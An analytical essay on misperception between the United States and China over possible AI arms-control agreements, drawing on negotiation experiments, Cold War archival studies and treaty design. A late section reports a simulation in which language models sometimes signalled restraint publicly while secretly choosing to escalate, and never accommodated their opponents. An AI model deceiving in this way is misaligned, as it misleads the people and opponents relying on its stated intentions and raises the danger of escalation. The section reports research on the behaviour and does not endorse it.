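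If Washington did propose a cap on AI, Beijing would have reason to ask whether it would lock in the American lead. In 1964 the Soviet Union turned down a missile freeze that would have left it permanently behind. If Beijing proposed a cap, Washington would suspect that China wanted time to catch up. Either government could be sincere, but to show it, it would have to do something that an insincere government would be unwilling to do.

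### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

A treaty on AI would be easier to write if both sides were worried about the same danger. Finke considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, and asks how the parties would decide when to relax the limit. He assumes that they regard the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. He points out that leading figures in AI from the United States and China signed a statement to that effect in 2023, and argues that governments willing to negotiate such a limit would probably share the belief.

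The second reason makes the assumption safer but less informative, because the assumption then applies only to governments that have already decided to negotiate a limit. Neither the United States nor China is known to have decided this, and the signatories of the 2023 statement were not speaking for their governments. Trump's description of AI in Shenzhen is hard to reconcile with a belief that it is as dangerous as nuclear war. Xi's remarks about human control are closer to that belief, but they are brief and public, and don't show how much he would give up to reduce the risk.

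Finke himself warns that the parties would have to agree on their reasons for the limit as well as on the limit itself. Those reasons might include losing control of AI, military uses, engineered pandemics or unemployment. Suppose Norland accepts a limit because it fears losing control of AI, and Estmark accepts it because it fears mass unemployment. Five years later, researchers find a reliable way to control advanced AI. Norland wants to raise the limit, but Estmark's reason for it still applies. Each might accuse the other of having lied about its motives, although they had only failed to compare them.

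None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets out specific conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has completed a leading AI data centre, so a signatory could respond before an outsider with new chips caught up.

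A government that wrongly assumes the other side shares its fear could also design a treaty badly. Finke reasons that governments will accept more intrusion and less freedom to leave a treaty if they think the danger is greater, as they did with nuclear inspection. If Norland overestimated Estmark's fear, it might propose inspections that Estmark found intolerable and then misread the refusal.

### How the United States might make restraint believable

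Patell and Guest consider a different danger. If China or Russia thought that AI was about to give the United States overwhelming power, it might attack to prevent this, even if AI could never have provided that power. Patell and Guest therefore ask how Washington could convince its rivals that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

They identify two obstacles to making promises credible. First, the temptation to break a promise could grow enormously. Suppose Norland publicly vows to respect Estmark's independence and would lose ten points in reputation by breaking the vow. If domination would be worth four points today, even an aggressive Norland will keep its word. If powerful AI later makes domination worth 100 points, an aggressive Norland will break it, so it can make the vow now and wait. Second, Norland may lose fewer than ten points by breaking the vow, since voters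 might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary in their own country's favour.

The second obstacle is that leaders and their aims change. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Even if Xi believed him completely, that assurance could last only as long as Trump's time in office, of which about two years remained. Reagan's 1986 offer to share missile defences had the same weakness.

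Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would not require major technical breakthroughs. These include diplomacy, rules about other countries' sovereignty in the specifications for AI models' behaviour, and hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Others concern personnel, internal controls on the use of AI, and war powers. Patell and Guest consider escrow arrangements, defensive "shields" and systems that automatically lose their abilities much more speculative. The strongest measures would be what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that leave the United States barely able to threaten its rivals' survival, whatever its leaders later want.

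They concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use it. But rivals are unlikely to be certain. Suppose Estmark would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that Norland would destroy it. If Norland is sure to acquire a decisive weapon, Estmark must be at least 80 per cent confident of its restraint. If Estmark thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that Norland will acquire the weapon, 34 per cent confidence is enough. Modest reassurance might then be useful, though export controls and speeches about winning would work against it.

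### Provisional answers

Judging from their public statements, the United States wants to stay ahead in AI and to hear about serious accidents, while China wants fewer restrictions on its technology and stable relations while Trump is in office. Both say they want humans to stay in control. American politicians often assume that China is racing, but the available evidence does not establish this. Chinese spokesmen describe the American restrictions as containment, which is partly accurate, since Bessent openly defends them as a way to keep the lead. The clearest misunderstandings so far are about what words mean and how much authority the people using them have, and negotiators could correct many of these with little effort.

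The two governments have made some small agreements, so there are clearly some that both prefer to no agreement. It is unknown whether they could agree to limit AI itself. Neither has published the minimum terms it would accept, and their leaders may not have decided on any. Outsiders cannot know whether Xi accepted Bessent's version of the military understanding, whether Chinese leaders privately aim to reach AGI first, or what American officials would offer in return for inspections. Some records may stay closed for decades, as the Soviet papers on biological weapons have.

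The incident channel may provide better evidence sooner. If negotiators agree on a list of events and both sides then report them, the ambiguity of *anquan* was probably a real obstacle. If they agree on the list but the reports do not come, the problem was something other than translation.

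## How often negotiators misread each other, and what reduces it

The experiments, surveys and archival studies covered here don't show how often governments misread each other. Bargaining experiments measure misreading most exactly. Psychologists give each participant a private list showing how many points each possible term is worth to them, so the researchers know exactly what both sides want and can check what each believes about the other. But the participants are mostly students, and the stakes are small. Surveys of politicians and archival studies come closer to real governments but measure misreading less exactly. To show that Khrushchev misread Kennedy, for example, a historian has to use records that may be incomplete or closed to work out what both men wanted.

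### How two sides settle on something neither wants

Suppose Norland and Estmark are negotiating three terms of a treaty on their virus laboratories. The points show how much each side values each option.

| Term | Options | Norland's points | Estmark's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 12 / 6 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 20 |
| Length of the treaty | 2 / 10 / 20 years | 20 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 40 |
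| Deadline for reporting accidents | A day / a week / a month | 20 / 10 / 0 | 20 / 10 / 0 |

Each delegation sees only its own points. Both want accident reports within a day, but Norland's delegates assume that Estmark wants the opposite of what they want. They expect to have to give up inspections to get a one-day rule, so they propose a week as a fair compromise. Estmark's delegates have made the same assumption about Norland, so they take this as a concession and accept it. Each side thinks it has talked the other down from a month, but each gets 10 points when a one-day rule would have given it 20.

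If they also split the difference on the other two terms, each ends up with 40 points. Each would get 50 if they discovered that they agree about accident reports. They could get 60 each if they also noticed that Norland cares more about inspections and Estmark more about the treaty's length, and settled on 12 inspections a year for 20 years.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, distinguished two ways negotiators misread each other. In an incompatibility error, a negotiator overlooks an issue on which both sides want the same thing. In a fixed-sum error, a negotiator thinks that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and so overlooks trades between issues. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, which suggests that correcting one may not correct the other.

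In two studies by Thompson and Hastie, most participants began by assuming that the other party's interests were completely opposed to their own (the fixed-sum assumption). They learned most in the first few minutes of talking, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never realised that they and their partner had fully compatible interests. A companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the fixed-sum assumption in numerical estimates, in rating scales and in what participants said when thinking aloud, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one way of measuring it.

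*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes one of Thompson's simulations, in which pairs negotiated eight issues and both sides had the same preference on two of them. Thirty-nine per cent of pairs missed the outcome they both wanted on at least one of those two issues. Pairs therefore missed the shared outcome between 20 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on how many missed it on both issues. Negotiators who did reach the shared outcome often believed they had beaten the other side, which could make them overconfident in their next negotiation.

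Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were widespread. These agreements don't prove that the negotiators misread each other, because the paper also reports that people sometimes accept a worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible. For example, a Norland delegate who wanted one-day reports, and had guessed that Estmark did too, might still pretend to resist them in the hope of getting something in return, and end up with one-week reports.

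### Wishes that feel more obvious than they are

Jervis proposed that governments that do not hide their intentions assume others perceive those intentions accurately. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec tested a similar idea on individuals in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (2003). They paired 24 Cornell undergraduates who did not know each other and asked each pair to divide eight social psychologists between two university campuses. The two students in a pair got different lists of how many points each psychologist was worth, from −5 to +5, and were told to keep their lists secret. After about five minutes and again at the end, each student guessed which psychologists their partner valued most and least, and estimated how likely their partner was to guess theirs.

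| | Average estimate that the partner would guess correctly | Partners who did |
|---|---|---|
| Early, most valuable | 69% | 71% |
| Early, least valuable | 58% | 50% |
| End, most valuable | 72% | 58% |
| End, least valuable | 76% | 63% |

The early differences were small enough to be due to chance. By the end, the students overestimated their partners by 14 and 13 percentage points. Their partners still did far better than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, so the students had revealed a good deal, but less than they thought. The sample was so small that a few people could shift the percentages substantially. The fall from 71 to 58 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap on the most valuable psychologist, is a difference of three students.

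The second study was larger, and it was closer to a diplomat's task because the participants were trying to make themselves understood. 240 business students negotiated over an imaginary seaport in groups of six. The student representing the investors estimated how many of the other five could tell how important each of five issues was to the investors. After the final vote, these students overestimated the number for their four most important issues. They had taken courses that taught them to share such information, and when the researchers asked 22 other students who had just done the exercise, all of them said they had mostly shared their preferences instead of hiding them.

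One possible explanation is that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. To test this, Van Boven and colleagues told observers a negotiator's preferences and showed them a video of the negotiation. If knowledge alone caused the error, the observers should have made it as strongly as the negotiators did. The researchers concluded that knowledge alone could not explain it. The negotiators apparently felt that their wishes had become apparent during the talks. This would make the error hard for them to notice, since someone who believes the other side already understands has no reason to explain again. Wiesner may have been in this position in 1962, if he thought Fedorov could tell encouragement from an offer.

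### The same proposal from a rival

Congressman Floyd Spence said of the SALT talks with the Soviet Union that "if it is in their best interests, it can't be in our best interest". Bazerman quotes this as an example of the fixed-sum error in arms control, and describes a 1990 study by the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger that measured something close to it. Ross and Stillinger asked two groups to judge the same arms reduction proposal, telling one group, correctly, that it came from Gorbachev and the other that it came from Reagan. In the Gorbachev group, 56 per cent said the proposal strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 28 per cent said it favoured both sides equally. In the Reagan group, 27 per cent said it favoured the Soviet Union and 45 per cent said it favoured both sides equally.

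Some of this suspicion is reasonable. The respondents could not calculate the proposal's military effect, and governments usually propose terms that suit them, so knowing who had proposed it gave them useful evidence. Experts with time to study the terms should need that clue less. But officials often have to react before anyone has studied a proposal, which is probably one reason it mattered that Kennedy and Khrushchev each thought the other side had invented the "black boxes".

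### What politicians thought the superpowers wanted

In a perceptual dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but believes the other would rather arm alone. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) looked for this pattern by surveying United States senators and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing both countries' political declarations. The two sides perceived the payoffs differently, and both were wrong. Plous concluded that the nuclear arms race might fit a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma.

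Eight years later, Plous's *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) added a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. Plous argued that each superpower liked mutual reductions best, wanted above all to avoid disarming while the other armed, and thought the other's first choice was to arm while its rival disarmed. He now limited this claim to recent years, writing that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

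The evidence for a perceptual dilemma relies on what people say they prefer, which is a weakness. A senator risks nothing by telling a researcher that he prefers mutual disarmament, and he has voters who would like to hear it. Public declarations have the same problem, since American officials praised disarmament in 1946 and 1970 while preferring to keep their lead. The senators and stand-ins also did not decide how many missiles either country built.

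The Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter either superpower, but as outsiders they had to guess what each one wanted. In another survey with similar questions, Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, and often regarded both superpowers as aggressive. The surveys are good evidence that informed people disagreed about which game the superpowers were playing, but weaker evidence about which game it was.

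### Which signals officials believe

In March 1972 Nixon asked Gerard Smith whether the Soviet delegation was serious about SALT. Smith reported that the Russians were working more normal hours and drinking less. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a Boston College doctoral dissertation, opens with this exchange and then uses American archives to examine how officials in Washington assessed nine Soviet attempts at reassurance.

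| Soviet signal | American assessment, according to Bowen |
|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal of May 1955 | Incorrect |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | Incorrect |
| Troop reductions, 1956 | Incorrect |
| Troop reductions, 1960 | Correct |
| SALT I | Correct |
| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Incorrect |
| Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Correct |
| SALT II | Correct |
| Troop reductions, 1988 | Correct |

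Five of the nine American assessments were correct. Bowen chose the cases to test his theory against its rivals, so this is not an estimate of how often Washington was right in general. Officials misjudged all three signals from 1955 and 1956 but only one of the six that followed. They may have learned from experience or had better intelligence, but nine cases are too few to tell. An assessment of a long negotiation can also be rated correct overall and still include mistakes. Bowen rates the American assessment in SALT I as correct, but Kissinger seems to have been wrong about whether Moscow would accept a limit of one ABM site around each capital.

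In costly signalling theory, a gesture's credibility depends on how much the state making it gives up, but Bowen argues that officials look at who in that state bears the loss. A leader who cuts the army weakens the state, but he may be able to pass the burden on to his population. A leader who makes the cuts against his generals' wishes, and could lose his position if the other side doesn't respond, shows that he needs the policy to work. Bowen finds support for his argument in nine cases, all involving the same two countries.

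The theory also requires the other side to know about the risk. Khrushchev said he had used his standing with the Council of Ministers to get the offer of three inspections, which is close to what Bowen has in mind. But he told Cousins this only after Kennedy had rejected the offer.

Leaders and intelligence services in the same government may also judge an adversary by different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2014) compared the two groups in Britain before the Second World War and in the United States under Carter and Reagan. The intelligence services relied mainly on military capabilities, which they had the staff and training to track. Leaders gave more weight to vivid events and their own impressions of people they had met. Neither group reliably used the costly actions that theorists recommend as evidence of intentions. Friendly meetings with an adversary's leader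 could therefore reassure a president even while the adversary's missile modernisation alarmed intelligence analysts.

People's earlier opinions also affect how they interpret a signal, so a reassuring gesture may be least effective with the people it is meant to persuade. *The Price of Peace* (Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 Iran deal. The people who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

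Part of such a gap can arise without prejudice. Suppose a trustworthy government is twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to make a certain gesture. After seeing it, an observer who was 50 per cent confident that the government was trustworthy should become 67 per cent confident, while one who started at 10 per cent should rise only to 18. Both interpreted the gesture in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 49. A sceptic who decided that an untrustworthy government was just as likely to make the gesture would stay at 10 per cent.

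### What reduces the errors

The simplest remedy is for negotiators to tell the other side what matters most to them. Negotiators who understand each other generally earn more, but this could be because skilled negotiators are better at both. *3 Workplace Negotiation Myths Debunked* describes an experiment that avoids this problem because Thompson essentially forced some participants to reveal their priorities. Their partners did not take advantage of them, and both sides reached better deals than a control group. The participants revealed how they ranked the issues, not the least they would accept. In the virus treaty, Estmark could say that it cares most about the treaty's length without disclosing that it would sign for 30 points.

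A government that is unwilling to say even this much can learn about the other side by making several offers at once, as Bazerman recommends. Norland could make Estmark these three:

- 12 inspections, 20 years, reports within a day
- 6 inspections, 2 years, reports within a day
- 12 inspections, 10 years, reports within a week

Each offer is worth 60 points to Norland, so Norland doesn't mind which one Estmark chooses. To Estmark, the first is worth 60 points and the others 30 each. If Estmark shows interest only in the first, Norland learns that a long treaty matters a great deal to Estmark. The United States similarly offered the Soviet Union a choice of ABM limits in August 1970. The Soviet answer showed a preference but not the reason for it.

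Bazerman also suggests that, after signing an agreement, the two sides ask a third party to look for terms that would be better for both. Either side can veto the result and keep the agreement they have. If Norland and Estmark had settled for 40 points each, a mediator who had seen both lists could propose the deal worth 60. Neither side would risk much by agreeing to this procedure, but the mediator would need honest lists, and Bazerman recommends it without reporting results. A mediator's reports are harder to use before there is an agreement to fall back on, as with the Omani foreign minister's optimism in February 2026.

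Meeting in person seems to help in the laboratory, where people learn quickly once they start talking, but it can also make them too eager to agree. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* reports that people chose an option that was worse for them significantly more often when it was labeled "Agreement" instead of "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted terms worse than their best alternative. Meetings between leaders have also had mixed results. Reagan and Gorbachev came to understand each other's positions at Reykjavik, but Chamberlain left his 1938 meeting with Hitler thinking that Hitler would keep his word. Bowen tested whether face-to-face contact explains which signals officials believe, and thought that political risk explained his cases better.

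Another common suggestion is to imagine the situation from the other side. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) tested this in parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics. In both countries they found that people fail to see how their own side's defensive actions will look to the other, as theorists of the security dilemma fear. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people saw a threat to their identity or their country's goals. An American who thinks carefully about what China wants in the South China Sea may understand the Chinese position better and like it less. This fits Grynaviski's argument that real understanding can expose a conflict. Diplomats, who negotiate the treaties and spend years studying one country, may react differently from the public.

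A government can also correct a misreading by showing restraint first. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) compared two strategies in an experiment. One matched whatever the other player did, and the other began with unconditional cooperation and matched after that. Matching alone kept the competition going, and the cooperative opening worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. If Estmark arms because it expects Norland to arm, and Norland matches, Estmark sees what it expected to see. A period of restraint by Norland at the start would contradict Estmark's false belief, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has no such belief to correct.

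Based on such evidence, Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit. The limit would cap the loss if the other side turned out to be hostile. Kennedy's promise in June 1963 not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests was an initiative of this kind, and may have helped. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons went further but did not persuade Moscow. Nobody there could observe whether it was true, whereas players in a laboratory game always learn what the other player did.

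### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a nuclear crisis game played only by large language models (AI systems that generate text). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model had to write an assessment of its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then choose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

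The models sometimes signalled restraint while choosing to escalate. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' signals were credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Payne sees the results as support for Jervis's work on misperception, but also finds the models' reasoning about their opponents impressive. The models were also hard to predict from their past play. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude won 100 per cent without a deadline and 33 per cent with one. An opponent that judged GPT-5.2 by its passive play in the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it would act as a deadline approached.

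Some of the mistrust came from the design of the games. Payne let the models' memory of ordinary moves fade but kept major betrayals prominent. He also added random accidents that made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen, and only that player was told it was an accident. Human leaders do remember betrayals and suffer accidents, but how much these mattered in the games depended on the settings.

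The results are weak evidence about diplomats. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If models and experts behave differently in the same scenario, the error rate of one can't be used to estimate the other's. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) adds that simplified tests can mislead when people treat them as a measure of diplomatic judgement. Real negotiators can propose almost anything, several aims compete within each government, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. The simulations are more relevant to governments that might ask a model what a rival intends.

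### From students to governments

*Negotiating Deals* (De Dreu, 2014), a review for policymakers, offers the lessons of this research to politicians and diplomats, as well as leaders, employees, parents and children. De Dreu notes that negotiators fill gaps in their knowledge from their own perspective, and that mutual respect and freedom from pressure help reduce misunderstanding. This is probably true of diplomats too, though the size of the effect among them is less certain.

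The Cornell students had about half an hour and a chance to win something like a $50 gift certificate. Arms negotiators have months, expert staffs, intelligence reports and notes of earlier meetings, so they get many more chances to catch a mistake. But they also face sources of error that the students did not, such as false reports from a double agent, which the FBI used against Soviet intelligence, and secret second channels opened without their knowledge.

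The experimenters also gave each student one fixed list of points, whereas the American terms in 1946 changed when Truman appointed Baruch. Thompson (1990), in *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, found that personality seemed to make little difference to how people bargain, but she suggested that the people in the samples might have been too similar for its effect to show. Her finding therefore doesn't establish that it made no difference whether Oppenheimer or Baruch wrote the plan.

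Once a pair of students agrees, the experimenter hands out the points. But either side could cheat on an arms agreement for years after signing it, so two governments may refuse to sign even if they understand each other's priorities perfectly. Better communication can get Norland and Estmark from 40 points to 60 only if each expects the other to keep the treaty.

The experimenters also chose to include compatible issues, so their results don't show how often governments have them. A tendency to miss shared preferences does a lot of harm if governments share many of them and very little if they share few. The Americans and Soviets who argued over inspections in 1963 may have been as prone to the incompatibility error as the students, but they really did want different numbers of inspections.
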